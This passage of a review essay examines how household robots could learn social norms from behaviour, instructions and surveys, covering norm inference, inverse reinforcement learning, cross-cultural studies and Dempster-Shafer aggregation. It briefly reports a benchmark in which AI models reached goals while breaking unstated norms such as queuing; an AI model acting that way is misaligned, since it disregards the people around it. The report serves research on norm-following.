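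Kasenberg and colleagues object to solving this by adding the patient's current wish to the state, because a designer who knows which facts to add practically knows the norm already. If the designer stored the whole history instead, the robot would never be in the same state twice. Norm inference avoids the problem because each candidate rule comes with a small state machine that keeps track of exactly what the rule requires. They concede that a recurrent neural network could also learn what to keep track of, but doubt that anyone could interpret the result. The argument about memory is weaker now that the models Kim and colleagues tested can use remembered conversations, so the case for norm inference depends more on interpretability.

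Norm inference also has limits. Kasenberg and colleagues say that it could in principle find the consent rule, but that the rule's complexity would make the search very long. They also acknowledge that someone must supply the vocabulary, such as "consent given", although IRL usually needs a similar list of features. Asking questions might shorten the search. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggested that a learner could invent new situations and ask the demonstrator to act in them. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) is part of a line of research on learning temporal rules through queries.

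Defenders of reward models can reply that these models tolerate noise. A common form of IRL assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the better action, as in the softmax rule from the previous section. If Ana leaves her papers out on nine evenings in ten, the model sets the value of leaving them about 2.2 higher than the value of moving them, which already allows for the one tidy evening. In plain logic, that evening breaks the rule "always papers not away".

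The violation cost partly answers this reply, because the tidy evening added only 1 to Ana's cost. But unlike a reward model, it does not give the probability that she will tidy up tomorrow. The reward model seems better for predicting Ana, while the written rule is better for telling her what the robot thinks she wants. A robot can have both.

Kasenberg and colleagues also tested norm inference on demonstrators that had no norms. In each of 50 trials, the demonstrator pursued randomly assigned rewards on a four-by-four grid. The method still inferred rules, and a robot that followed them often earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. They count this as a success, because treating an agent as if it followed norms can predict its behaviour even when it follows none. But the result is a reason for caution if a robot needs to know what Ana and Ben demand of each other, because the method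 will also infer rules from mere habits.

Behaviour can also mislead when several norms apply. Kasenberg (2018) points out in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* that behaviour may be a compromise between inconsistent norms, so the robot would have to learn the norms' relative weights too.

### What people do and what they approve of

Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which concern what people commonly do, from injunctive norms, which concern what people approve or disapprove of. These correspond roughly to prevalence and deontic force, both of which Malle's group requires in its definition of a norm. Observing what people do gives direct evidence only of prevalence.

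In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle imagine a newcomer to a library that has a "No talking" sign, but where some people are whispering and others are talking loudly. One observer might conclude that the library forbids talking, and another that it permits talking because a group was chatting at the checkout counter.

In one proposal, the robot treats signs, remarks and observed actions alike as evidence. Each comes from a source that endorses a norm, rejects it or leaves it open, and the robot weights each source by its reliability. For example, a patron who sits quietly counts as endorsing the norm of being quiet.

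By the same logic, a patron who talks would count as endorsing talk, and eight talking patrons would outweigh the sign unless the designer gave the sign much more weight. Yet the talkers may agree with the sign. Someone who lowers their voice when a librarian walks past gives evidence of the norm they were breaking. Sarathy and colleagues tested their algorithm on people's answers to direct questions about what was permissible in pictured scenes, so the test does not show whether behaviour is a good substitute for endorsement. Their example includes a better clue, the frowns of other patrons. A robot that recorded reactions as well as actions could tell a widespread practice from an accepted one, at least where people show their disapproval.

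Following both injunctive and descriptive norms might seem safest for a robot. In *The Impact of Social Norm Violations on Participants’ Perception*, Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues (2023) ran a competitive scavenger hunt in which a robot broke both kinds, for example by cheating and making loud noises. A control group played with a robot that did not. People who met the norm-breaking robot noticed its behaviour, and the two groups differed significantly in their trust, enjoyment and discomfort. Lawrence and colleagues conclude that people expected the robot to follow both kinds of norm.

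The comparison supports a weaker conclusion, because the same group experienced both kinds of violation. It can't show how much each contributed, or whether breaking a descriptive norm would have bothered anyone by itself. The two kinds of norm also didn't conflict in this game, but they do in the library, where a robot that talks as the patrons do ignores the sign.

### Driving the way people think they drive

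People's behaviour can also differ from what they want a machine to do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested the common assumption that a self-driving car should copy its owner's driving style. Driving style is closer to a preference than a norm, but the learner faces the same problem.

Basu and colleagues had fifteen students drive a 9.6-mile course in a simulator. In a later session, the students were passengers in simulated cars with four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The students did not know that one of the styles was theirs, and the researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings to disguise it. The students rated each style on four driving tasks for how much they would like it for everyday use and how similar it was to their own driving.

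Participants preferred a more defensive driving style than their own (p = .0121). On each task, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, and the correlation between the preferred and believed styles was .86. But between 46% and 67% failed to identify their real style, which correlated only .40 with the one they believed was theirs. A person who asked the car to "drive like me" would be asking for a more defensive style than their recorded driving.

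The main finding is fragile. Basu and colleagues pooled each person's choices on four tasks as if they were independent, which probably makes the p-value too small. Six of the fifteen participants never preferred a style different from their own. The difference was significant on only two of the tasks, and on another, participants on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own. The close match between the style participants preferred and the style they believed was theirs could also come from how they were asked. They gave both ratings in the same interview, and someone who enjoys a ride may be inclined to say it matches their own driving.

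Even so, the study gives a good reason not to treat demonstrations as instructions. Basu and colleagues note that people can easily demonstrate how they drive but may be unable to show how they want to be driven. Similarly, Ana can't show the robot what it is like to come home to a table that someone else has cleared.

### Whether people hold robots to the same norms

Learning from human behaviour also assumes that the norms for people apply to robots. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments in which 316 participants judged a repairman or a repair robot that could divert a runaway rail car, killing one person to save several. Participants expected the robot more strongly than the human to make the sacrifice, and blamed it more when it did not. They generally considered the sacrifice permissible for the human, but blamed him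 more for making it than for doing nothing.

The finding about blame has held up better than the finding about norms. *Which robot am I thinking about?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016) found the difference in blame again, and also that people seemed to picture a mechanical robot. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reanalysed the first experiment from 2015 and added two more. One used a similar dilemma with 503 people in Japan. The other used a more graphic version, in which saving four miners meant dropping a fifth through a chute. Its final analysis included 712 people in Japan and 422 in the United States.

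| Share who considered the sacrifice permissible | For a robot | For a human |
|---|---|---|
| United States, first experiment of 2015 | 73.5% | 65.4% |
| Japan, similar dilemma | 64.7% | 54.8% |
| United States, chute dilemma | 54.8% | 56.8% |
| Japan, chute dilemma | 50.6% | 39.7% |

Neither American difference is statistically reliable, and Komatsu and colleagues mention further American replications in which the norms for humans and robots were indistinguishable. The Japanese participants, however, gave the robot more latitude. Blame followed a similar pattern in both countries. In the chute dilemma, people blamed the robot and the human about equally for acting, but they blamed the robot more for doing nothing, with an average of 23.7 compared with 14.3 for the human. Among the Americans alone, this difference was in the same direction but not significant.

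These figures leave out people who refused to treat a robot as a moral agent, who were 25% of the Americans and 19% of the Japanese assigned to judge the robot in the chute dilemma. The extra expectations also don't mean people always want robots to save the most people. In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, a series of eight experiments with 3,752 participants, people judged a robot more positively for rescuing one innocent victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident.

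*I Need Your Advice…* (2021) also summarises this research as showing that people generally apply similar norms to humans and robots but sometimes blame them differently. The shared norms are mildly encouraging for robots that learn by watching people, but the difference in blame is a reason for caution about copying what people *don't* do. If Ana never clears her papers and the robot follows her example, she may blame it for an omission that she would excuse in herself. This is a guess, since judgments about runaway trains may not apply to household chores.

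### When Ana's words and habits differ

Ana has told the robot to clear the table, but she leaves her own papers there on nine evenings in ten. She may not mind the papers, she may be untidy, or she may be leaving the clearing up to the robot. In the last two cases she still wants the papers moved, so the robot only has to test whether she minds them.

**If the robot trusts the statement**, it moves the papers. This is wrong if Ana was thinking only of plates, but right if she is untidy or has delegated the work. Her statement has one advantage over her habits, because it was about what the robot should do rather than what she does herself. The driving study supports this a little, because people's beliefs about their own driving style matched what they wanted better than their actual driving did. Trusting statements works poorly when nobody has enforced them for years, as with an old sign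 in an office kitchen.

If the robot trusts Ana's behaviour over what she says, it leaves the papers, which is right only if she does not mind them. But if the robot clears the table every night, Ana has less reason to do so, and her growing untidiness would look like growing indifference. Her behaviour on evenings when the robot is away or being repaired would be more informative. Under this rule, the robot would also conclude that Ana accepts papers on the table, so it would no longer register her disagreement with Ben, and he would get his way without anyone having asked her.

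**Treat both as noisy evidence.** The robot estimates how likely Ana is to say and do these things under each explanation. Suppose it starts out undecided, and thinks her instruction is four times as likely if she wants the papers moved as if she does not mind them. After the instruction alone, it is 80% confident that she wants them moved. Suppose also that a person who does not mind papers leaves them out on 90% of evenings. The effect of the ten evenings then depends on what the robot assumes about people who do want them moved:

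| Assumption about people who want the papers moved | Probability that Ana wants them moved |
|---|---|
| They leave them out on 80% of evenings, expecting the robot to clear up | 73% |
| They leave them out on 30% of evenings | 0.1% |
| The same 30%, but the ten evenings count as one observation of a habit | 57% |

The same words and the same ten evenings can thus make the robot fairly confident that Ana wants her papers moved or almost certain that she doesn't, depending on its assumptions. The second row is the most dangerous because it counts one habit as ten independent pieces of evidence, and a robot that watches every day will collect hundreds. Weighing the evidence is still useful if the assumptions are reasonable, since it lets the robot consider how bad each mistake would be. At 73%, it should move the papers unless wrongly moving them would be more than about 2.8 times as bad as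 wrongly leaving them. By that standard, it can probably put them in a neat pile on the sideboard, but it shouldn't put them in the recycling bin.

The robot could tell Ana that she usually leaves her papers out and ask whether it should put them away too. This distinguishes the explanations directly and takes her a few seconds. She may answer as the person she would like to be, but that is less of a problem when the question is about what the robot should do rather than what she does. Asking about every object in the flat would take more of her time.

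It seems best for the robot to follow Ana's instruction in a way that is easy to undo, and to use her behaviour to decide when a question is worth the interruption. Nine cluttered evenings in ten are a good reason to ask her once, but not to overrule her. The robot should treat Ben the same way, because judging one of them by words and the other by deeds would favour one of them before either had made a case. If Ana answers that her papers should go, the robot has a clear instruction about her papers, but still has none about Ben's that both of them accept.

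## Telling contexts and communities apart

Before the robot treats Ana's and Ben's instructions as a disagreement, it should check that Ana and Ben have the same situation in mind. If Ana cares mainly about Friday dinners and Ben about his Sunday accounts, the robot can satisfy them both. How often this works depends on how much norms vary between contexts, which psychologists have tried to measure.

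### Which norms belong to which scene

Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of four everyday scenes each, from a set of eight that included a library, a beach, a restaurant and a boardroom. People had up to 60 seconds per scene to type actions. Some typed what one is "supposed to do here" and others what one is "not allowed to do here". Two research assistants grouped answers that meant the same thing, such as "read" and "read books". The researchers then listed the ten most common answers of each type for each scene.

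On average, 77% of people named a scene's top prescription, but only about one in five named the tenth. The lists of prescriptions for different scenes hardly overlapped, with 70 of the 80 entries (87.5%) appearing for only one scene. Prohibitions overlapped far more. Only 37 of the 80 (46%) were unique to a scene, and one appeared in five scenes.

Sarathy and colleagues report a similar experiment with 100 people, some of whom listed what is allowed. They kept the top seven answers for each scene and found that 95% of prescriptions and 84% of permissions were unique to one scene. The figure for prescriptions is higher than the earlier experiment's 87.5% partly because the lists were shorter. A norm in a top-ten list could match any of 70 entries from the other seven scenes, but one in a top-seven list could match only 49. If every match is equally likely, shortening the lists would raise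 the 87.5% to about 91%, which is half the difference. The other half is about two norms and could easily come from having different participants. The 84% for permissions isn't comparable with the earlier 46%, which is for prohibitions.

People may also fail to think of a norm that applies in a scene. Malle and colleagues therefore ran a detection experiment in which 100 people judged 14 actions for each scene, seven from that scene's own list and seven from the lists for other scenes. Participants pressed a key to indicate whether each action was prescribed in the scene or, in another condition, whether it was prohibited.

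People accepted over 90% of a scene's own prescriptions, but also about half of those from elsewhere. For prohibitions, acceptance rates were all between 70% and 82%, and only slightly higher for the scene's own. People recognised a scene's own prescriptions in 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, but took about 1.4 to 1.5 seconds to recognise prohibitions.

Malle and colleagues conclude that norms were very specific to their contexts in both experiments. This seems too strong for the second, where half of the borrowed prescriptions also applied. People asked about a boardroom may not think to mention politeness, but they still expect it there. The scenes also had little in common, and a cave and a boardroom probably share fewer norms than Ana's kitchen and dining room. The figures therefore probably overstate how much norms vary within a home.

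The difference between prescriptions and prohibitions is still useful when a robot enters an unfamiliar room. The robot can keep its prohibitions as defaults, but it needs to find out what it is supposed to do there. The defaults can still have exceptions, such as Ben's papers before dinner on a Friday.

### Switching norms on and off

A robot could learn such exceptions by adding the context to the state of its Markov decision process, but the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. Guo, Wang and colleagues address this in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (2020) by keeping the task and the context separate. The state s describes the task, such as the robot's position. The context c describes whatever decides which norms matter, such as whether each guest at a party wants a drink.

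The robot learns one reward function for its task, R₀, and one for each norm, R₁ to R_K. It also learns an activation function, a small neural network that takes s and c and returns a weight a_k for each reward function. The weights add up to 1. At each step the robot observes the state and context, calculates the weights, and combines the rewards:

R(s) = Σ a_k(s, c) R_k(s)

It then chooses an action with the softmax rule. In a variant, it uses only the reward function with the largest weight.

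Suppose moving Ben's papers scores 3 under a tidiness norm and −4 under a norm of leaving papers alone. On Fridays the weights might be 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 4 = 2.3, so the robot moves the papers. On Sundays the weights might be 0.2 and 0.8, which gives −2.6, so it leaves them. Only the weights change between the two days. Because the robot stores the norms separately, it can also report which one prevailed.

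The robot learns the reward functions and weights together from demonstrations, adjusting both to make the demonstrator's actions more probable. If an action was much better than average under one norm's reward function, the update increases that norm's weight in that context.

The separation saves a lot of computation. For example, a robot on a 15-by-15 grid with five guests, each of whom either wants service or doesn't, has 225 positions and 32 contexts, or 7,200 combined states. The computation in each round grows with the square of the number of states, so using six reward functions over the 225 positions reduces it by a factor of about 170. With ten guests and eleven reward functions, the factor is about 95,000.

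To get this saving, Guo and colleagues assume that the context changes independently of what the robot does. That is often false in a home. A guest stops wanting a drink once the robot has served one, and Ben can't start his accounts if the robot has laid the table. The robot also has no model of how contexts change, so it can't predict that Ben will need the table at seven and leave it free at six.

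Guo and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, each with 500 demonstrations. In one, a robot waiter on its way to the kitchen had to serve the nearest guest who wanted something and avoid the others. In the other, a slow supply car followed a marathon runner and had to meet the runner only at stops where the runner took a break. The robot learned to help about as often as the demonstrator, although at first it also approached people who did not want help.

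Three older IRL methods also learned to help when there was only one guest or one supply stop, but two of them did not learn to leave the runner alone. Their running time grew exponentially with the number of guests or stops, while the new method's grew linearly. Bayesian IRL, one of the older methods, still handled the party with five guests and was faster than the new method at the sizes tested, but it did worse in the marathon.

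In both simulations, the robot received the correct context as a list of facts, and all the demonstrations followed the same rules. A real robot has to recognise the context itself, and its mistakes can lead it to learn the wrong norms. When Sarathy and colleagues later ran a learning algorithm on the detection data, an agent that was unsure whether it was in a library or a boardroom overestimated how acceptable it was to talk in the library. If Ana and Ben both gave demonstrations, the robot might also attribute their disagreement to the day of the week.

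### One set of norms for several places

*Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019) states norms in terms of abstract roles, actions and objects, so that a robot need not relearn every norm in each new place. Its "store" institution has rules such as "the buyer must pay at the place of payment" and "the buyer must get the goods before paying". A separate list, called a grounding, specifies who or what fills each part. For example, the buyer is a robot called Robby, the goods are a pack of batteries, and the place of payment is a cash register.

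The robot learned by trial and error and received a reward when it had fulfilled all the norms. Tomic and colleagues described the surroundings in the same abstract categories so that the robot could reuse what it learned. It received detailed information about "the goods", whatever they were, and very little about other items.

In a simulated shop with 13 items, this reduced the robot's input from 162 numbers to 39. Robots learned to shop properly in nearly all runs with the reduced input, but in only one of ten with the full input. When Tomic and colleagues changed the goods from batteries to a drill, the robot bought the drill without further training.

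They then used the same policy in a simulated factory yard, where a robot had to lift a box from a conveyor belt and take it to a container. "Pay" now meant "leave the box". The robot succeeded in most attempts, whereas one that started from scratch in the yard had learned almost nothing after four million steps. This result shows that a pattern of behaviour can transfer, but not that a social norm can, because the yard task doesn't involve buying anything.

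A household rule could use the same structure. For example, "the tidier must not move an owner's work while the owner is using it" could apply to Ben's accounts in one flat and a child's jigsaw in another. Someone would still have to write the rule and decide who fills each role. Tomic and colleagues acknowledge that their robot follows only one institution at a time, although a shopper must also avoid bumping into people and making too much noise.

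### What users in China and the United States want

Two communities can share a set of norms but give them different priorities. Li, Milani and colleagues surveyed 435 people in China and 301 in the United States for *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (2019). Participants read 15 scenarios in which norms competed and rated each possible action by a household robot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers randomly varied details such as whether an emergency was a fire or a burst pipe, and reported results for six scenarios.

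The two groups agreed on several points. Both wanted the robot to give way to someone walking on the wrong side of a hallway, and to ask for missing payment details instead of looking them up. If a guest might be allergic to a dish, both thought it best for the robot to tell only its owner. They differed more on the following actions:

| Situation | Robot's action | US average | Chinese average |
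|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency while the owner is in the bathroom | Enter at once | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| | Knock first | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| Someone asks about an outfit | Be honest | 5.40 | 4.69 |
| | Be tactful | 3.94 | 5.14 |
| A guest may be allergic to the food | Interrupt and tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| | Do nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 |

Some of these differences shrink or disappear in particular contexts. Chinese participants preferred tact when the outfit belonged to the owner or a friend, but for a stranger's outfit they preferred honesty by 5.61 to 4.47. This was much like the Americans, whose answers did not depend significantly on the relationship. A robot that had learned only that Chinese users want tact would therefore get the stranger's case wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the large gap over doing nothing about the allergy arose because food allergies are less common in Asia and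 people there take them less seriously. If so, the two groups disagreed more about how dangerous the allergy was than about how to treat a guest in danger.

Nationality is also a poor guide to what an individual wants. In the bathroom scenario, it accounted for only 3.9% of the variation in how people rated entering at once. Two randomly chosen Americans would typically differ by more than the two national averages did. In the allergy scenario, however, nationality accounted for 39% of the variation in how people rated doing nothing. These figures may not reflect culture alone, because the Chinese participants were about ten years younger on average and more of them were women. A manufacturer could use such surveys to choose a robot's starting norms, but Ana and Ben could easily disagree even if they grew up in the same town.

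### Overlapping contexts and the purpose of a norm

A robot that can keep dividing contexts can explain away any disagreement. If Ana gave her instruction on a rainy Tuesday and Ben gave his on a dry Thursday, both could be right if rain matters. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 contexts, and thirty remarks from Ana and Ben would leave nearly all of those contexts with no remarks at all. The robot would never find a contradiction, but it would also learn nothing it could use the next day. The robot should keep a distinction only if it helps predict what Ana and Ben will say next, or if they confirm it when asked.

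Contexts also overlap. A library contains a checkout desk and conference rooms, and Sarathy and colleagues note that the library's norms may not apply as strongly in some of these places as in others. More precise boundaries don't always help. Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, point out that measuring the threshold between a shop and the street to the inch could make a norm less workable.

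They argue that a norm's exceptions depend on its purpose, or "spirit". Medics who enter a library in an emergency may break the usual silence. If they carry the patient out through an office and a bookshop, people in all three places should let them work undisturbed, even though the places normally have different norms. An electrician making a critical repair nearby should carry on, because that work also protects people. These judgments would be hard to derive from a list of rooms and their rules. A person can also obey a norm's wording but miss its purpose, like someone who is asked to stop interrupting a discussion and then refuses to speak when invited.

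Ben's rule has a purpose too. If he wants his papers left alone so he can find his place in the accounts, the robot should still rescue them from a spilled glass of water. If he is worried about privacy, it should rescue them without reading them. The robot could not tell which purpose he had from a record of evenings when nobody touched the papers, but Ben could explain his reason in a sentence.

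Arnold and Scheutz argue against learning norms from behaviour alone. A robot that uses inverse reinforcement learning and has never seen anyone push a pedestrian out of the path of a truck would have no reason to do it. They propose that a robot should learn to recognise contexts, learn explicit norms for them, choose a consistent set to follow, and only then optimise its actions. They consider only the last step solved.

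They also doubt that training language models on human feedback would capture a norm's purpose, because it is unclear how many examples an instruction like "show her some respect" would need. This worry is reasonable, but such models are also trained on a great deal of text about why people follow norms. Experiments are needed to show whether they can apply that knowledge.

### Vision-language models as judges of norms

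*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 questions about first-person videos in which norms conflict. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and helping competes with staying safe. Models had to pick the most appropriate of five actions and the best justification for it. The best model got both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. In a sample the researchers examined, over 70% of the errors came from mistakes in reasoning about norms and under 25% from mistakes in perception.

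More recent models often fail to act on norms they have learned. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro in 550 simulated scenes. In each scene, a robot could reach its goal with or without breaking an unstated norm, such as waiting in a queue. The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. They complied more often when told the general type of norm, and more often still when told the rule itself.

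They also gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help, and a description of the relevant people and objects improved its compliance more than general norms retrieved from a large database. This suggests that the model's errors came mostly from not attending to the right details, rather than from lacking knowledge of norms. The result is compatible with the low rate of perception errors in *EgoNormia*, because a model can detect a queue without taking it into account when deciding whether to wait.

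An unfamiliar community poses a harder problem, because the model can't rely on general knowledge. In *NormGym* (2026), an agent has to work out a community's norm while completing its own task. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, it followed the norm and completed the task in 90.7% of cases, similar to the best human performance of 88.0%, so the main difficulty was finding out the norm. *SCENE* (2026) tests this in simulated group chats with opposite norms. One group might want members to acknowledge a useful message with just a reaction, while another considers that dismissive and expects a written reply, so a model that is always polite in the same way will fail in one of them.

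Models designed for robots are not necessarily better at social reasoning. In *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models*, Weiner and Korpan (2026) found that Google's Gemini Robotics-ER was better than the general-purpose GPT-4o-mini at judging whether a robot had made an error, but worse at detailed social judgments.

Most of these tests also show little about disagreement, because they score models against a single right answer. For *EgoNormia*, two people checked each question, and the researchers settled any differences. *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* (2026) compares models with average human ratings, and an average of 3 out of 5 could mean that everyone was lukewarm or that people were sharply divided.

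*From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026) preserves the differences between people. Its 54 participants each chose one of three or four walking paths in a series of scenes, and they often disagreed. In most scenes, a vision-language model's top two choices matched the main human preferences. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two paths picked at random would include the most popular one in half of the scenes with four paths and two-thirds of those with three.

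A vision-language model might well recognise that a man surrounded by receipts on a Sunday evening would rather not have his papers moved. But on a Tuesday with no accounts to finish and no guests coming, Ana may still want the papers moved and Ben may want them left. The context is then the same for both, so the robot has to combine their judgments somehow.

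## Combining the judgments of people who disagree

Sarathy and colleagues combine people's judgments into two numbers for each norm, which together show how many people endorse it and how much evidence the robot has. Recording only the share who say yes would leave out the amount of evidence, since the share could be 50% whether the robot has asked two people or two hundred.

### Belief and plausibility

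The two numbers come from Dempster-Shafer theory, which Olson and Forbus also used for the conflicting advice about eating on the bus. In ordinary probability, a robot that gives "permitted" a probability of 0.6 must give "not permitted" the other 0.4. Dempster-Shafer theory lets the robot leave some of its belief uncommitted. The robot divides one unit of belief, called mass, among the possible answers and sets of answers.

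Suppose a neighbour says that the robot may move papers in the flat, and the robot considers the neighbour 60% reliable. It puts a mass of 0.6 on "permitted". It puts the other 0.4 on the set "permitted or not permitted", because an unreliable remark isn't evidence for the opposite. Two quantities follow from this:

- **Belief** is the total mass that supports a claim. Here it is 0.6 for "permitted" and 0 for "not permitted".
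- **Plausibility** is 1 minus the belief in the opposite claim. Here it is 1 for "permitted" and 0.4 for "not permitted".

The uncertainty interval runs from belief to plausibility, so it is [0.6, 1] for "permitted". A robot that has heard nothing has the interval [0, 1]. One that has watched thousands of tosses of a fair coin has an interval close to [0.5, 0.5] for heads. A single probability of 0.5 could describe either state.

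### From answers to an interval

In the method of Sarathy and colleagues, the robot goes through its weighted sources one at a time and updates each norm N with the source's answers d:

Bel_new(N) = p₁ Bel_old(N) + p₂ Bel(N|d)

Pl_new(N) = p₁ Pl_old(N) + p₂ Pl(N|d)

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1 and determine how far the robot relies on what it already believed and on the new answers. Bel(N|d) is the belief in the norm given those answers:

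Bel(N|d) = Bel(N∩d) / [Bel(N∩d) + Pl(d\N)]

Here N∩d is the set of possibilities that fit the answers and in which the norm holds, and d\N is the set of those that fit the answers but in which it does not. A definite yes leaves d\N empty, so the belief is 1, while a definite no makes the belief 0. The plausibility has the same value in each case, so a yes contributes [1, 1] and a no contributes [0, 0]. Sarathy and colleagues do not say where a source's weight enters the calculation, but p₂ is the natural place for it.

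As an example, suppose a robot asks ten people in an office whether it may clear their desks. It starts from [0, 1] and uses p₂ = 0.1. The first yes raises belief to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and leaves plausibility at 1. A second yes raises belief to 0.19. If the robot happens to meet the five people who say yes first and the five who say no afterwards, it ends up with a different interval than if it had met them the other way round:

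| Order of answers | After five | After ten | Centre | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five yes, then five no | [0.41, 1] | [0.24, 0.59] | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Five no, then five yes | [0, 0.59] | [0.41, 0.76] | 0.58 | 0.35 |

The width is the same because each answer, yes or no, multiplies it by 0.9. The centre moves because the tenth answer has a weight of 0.1, while the first has only about 0.04. The effect can be much larger. If Ana says twenty times that the robot may move the papers and Ben then says ten times that it may not, the final interval is [0.31, 0.35], which is very narrow and well below two-thirds, the actual share of yes answers.

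Shrinking p₂ over time removes the effect. Suppose the first answer gets a p₂ of 1/2, the second 1/3, and so on down to 1/11 for the tenth. Every answer and the initial [0, 1] then end up with the same weight. After n answers, k of them yes, belief is k/(n + 1) and plausibility is (k + 1)/(n + 1). Five yes and five no answers give [0.45, 0.55] in any order. The interval then contains no more information than a tally of yes and no answers. Dempster-Shafer theory is more useful when some of the evidence is vague or comes from an unreliable source.

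Shrinking weights make the robot slow to notice when a community changes its mind, since the hundredth answer moves the interval by only about 1%. If p₂ is instead fixed at 0.1, an answer loses half its influence after about seven more answers. It seems better to count only each person's most recent answer. The robot would then respond when people change their minds, and nobody could gain influence by repeating themselves.

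With real answers, too, intervals can have different centres even when the interpretations are endorsed equally often. Wen, Siddiqui and Williams (2020), in *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms*, ran the same algorithm on people's interpretations of polite requests. For "Can you get some noodles?" addressed to a waiter, they had 37 sets of answers, and all six intervals were about 0.27 wide. Two interpretations, each endorsed in 43.2% of the answers, had intervals of [0.343, 0.610] and [0.308, 0.576]. Two others, each endorsed in 27%, had intervals much further apart, at [0.194, 0.461] and [0.024, 0.291].

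Wen and colleagues do not explain these differences. The order of the answers could explain the first pair, but not the second if p₂ was constant. Even if all ten yes answers had come first, belief would have ended at about 0.11, well above 0.024, so either the weights varied or one of the figures is wrong.

### The library and the boardroom

Sarathy and colleagues tested the method on people's answers about what is permitted in a library and in a boardroom, weighting everyone equally. Two simulated agents moved from the library into the boardroom. Agent 1 always knew which room it was in. Agent 2 was unsure near the threshold, so it applied what it learned there partly to both rooms. These are six of the twelve norms:

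| Action | People who said it was permitted | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in the library | 100% | [0.63, 1.0] | [0.75, 0.97] |
| Talking in the library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
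| Using computers in the boardroom | no data | [0, 1] | [0.13, 0.99] |

For all ten norms with data, Agent 1's interval contained the share of people who said yes. Agent 2's interval missed it for six of them, two by only 0.01. Agent 2 was also more certain about most norms, because it used the observations from the threshold twice. Its interval for talking in the library was 0.21 wide, compared with 0.37 for Agent 1, but lay entirely above the true share, so an interval can be narrow and still wrong if the agent learned from the wrong room.

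Agent 1 handled missing data well. Its interval for computers in the boardroom stayed at [0, 1] because nobody had answered about them. Agent 2 drew a weak conclusion about the boardroom from answers about the library.

In Sarathy and colleagues' results, the width of an agent's uncertainty interval depends on how many answers the agent has processed, and only the centre reflects how far people agree. Agent 1's intervals were all between 0.36 and 0.38 wide, including those for reading in the library, on which everyone agreed, and for talking there, on which people were split. These results don't support the paper's claim that the uncertainty left at the end reflects imperfect agreement among people.

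### Reading an interval

If the interval is narrow and centred near 0.5, the robot has collected judgments from many people and they are split, so asking more questions will only confirm that the community is divided. More questions will help when the interval is wide, wherever its centre is, because the robot has collected few judgments.

Disagreement is easy to confuse with a lack of evidence. In an illustration, Sarathy and colleagues describe the interval [0, 0.3] as narrow and as strong support for the belief that a norm does not apply, but they describe [0.3, 0.6] as wider and as showing little evidence either way. Both intervals are 0.3 wide, so the evidence is equally strong, and the second interval should mean that people disagree.

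They also suggest counting two robots as agreeing if their intervals overlap. By this test, a robot with no information agrees with every other robot, because its interval is [0, 1], which overlaps with every other interval.

Small communities cause another problem. Suppose Ana and Ben are the whole household, and the robot asks each of them whether it may move the papers. Ana says yes and Ben says no. The robot now knows the view of everyone in the home, but with p₂ = 0.1 the interval is [0.09, 0.9], which indicates almost complete ignorance. This happens because the interval is calculated as if Ana and Ben were a small sample from a large population. If the robot asked them again every evening, the interval would narrow, although the robot would have learned nothing new. A robot in a home should compare the number of people it has asked with the number who live there.

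The robot also needs a rule for turning an interval into a norm. Wen and colleagues accept a norm when the centre of its interval exceeds a threshold. They accepted 115 norms with a threshold of 0.5, but only six with 0.81. The threshold in effect puts a number on "enough" in Malle's definition of a norm, though Wen and colleagues discuss it as a trade-off between learning more norms and having to ask for clarification less often.

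A threshold on the centre of the interval also ignores its width. In the office example, a single yes gives [0.1, 1], whose centre is 0.55, so a robot with a threshold of 0.5 would accept the norm after hearing from one person. Wen and colleagues mention that the threshold could instead apply to belief, the lower end of the interval, which would require substantial evidence in favour of the norm.

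### What separate intervals hide

Suppose a robot asks forty ward staff whether it should knock on patients' doors and whether it should wait for an answer before going in. Twenty want it to do both, out of respect for privacy, and the other twenty want it to do neither, so that patients can sleep. Given enough answers, both intervals will be narrow and centred near 0.5. The intervals would look the same if ten people held each of the four possible combinations of views. A robot that settled the two norms separately might knock and then walk straight in, which none of the forty want.

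The mathematics could represent the two blocs, because the algorithm starts with every possible pattern of answers (2¹⁴ = 16,384 for 14 actions). Sarathy and colleagues also note that their format can handle norms that depend on each other, such as bans on yelling and on talking. But the algorithm outputs only one interval per norm, which doesn't show that there were two blocs. The same information can be lost when developers average many people's ratings to train an AI assistant.

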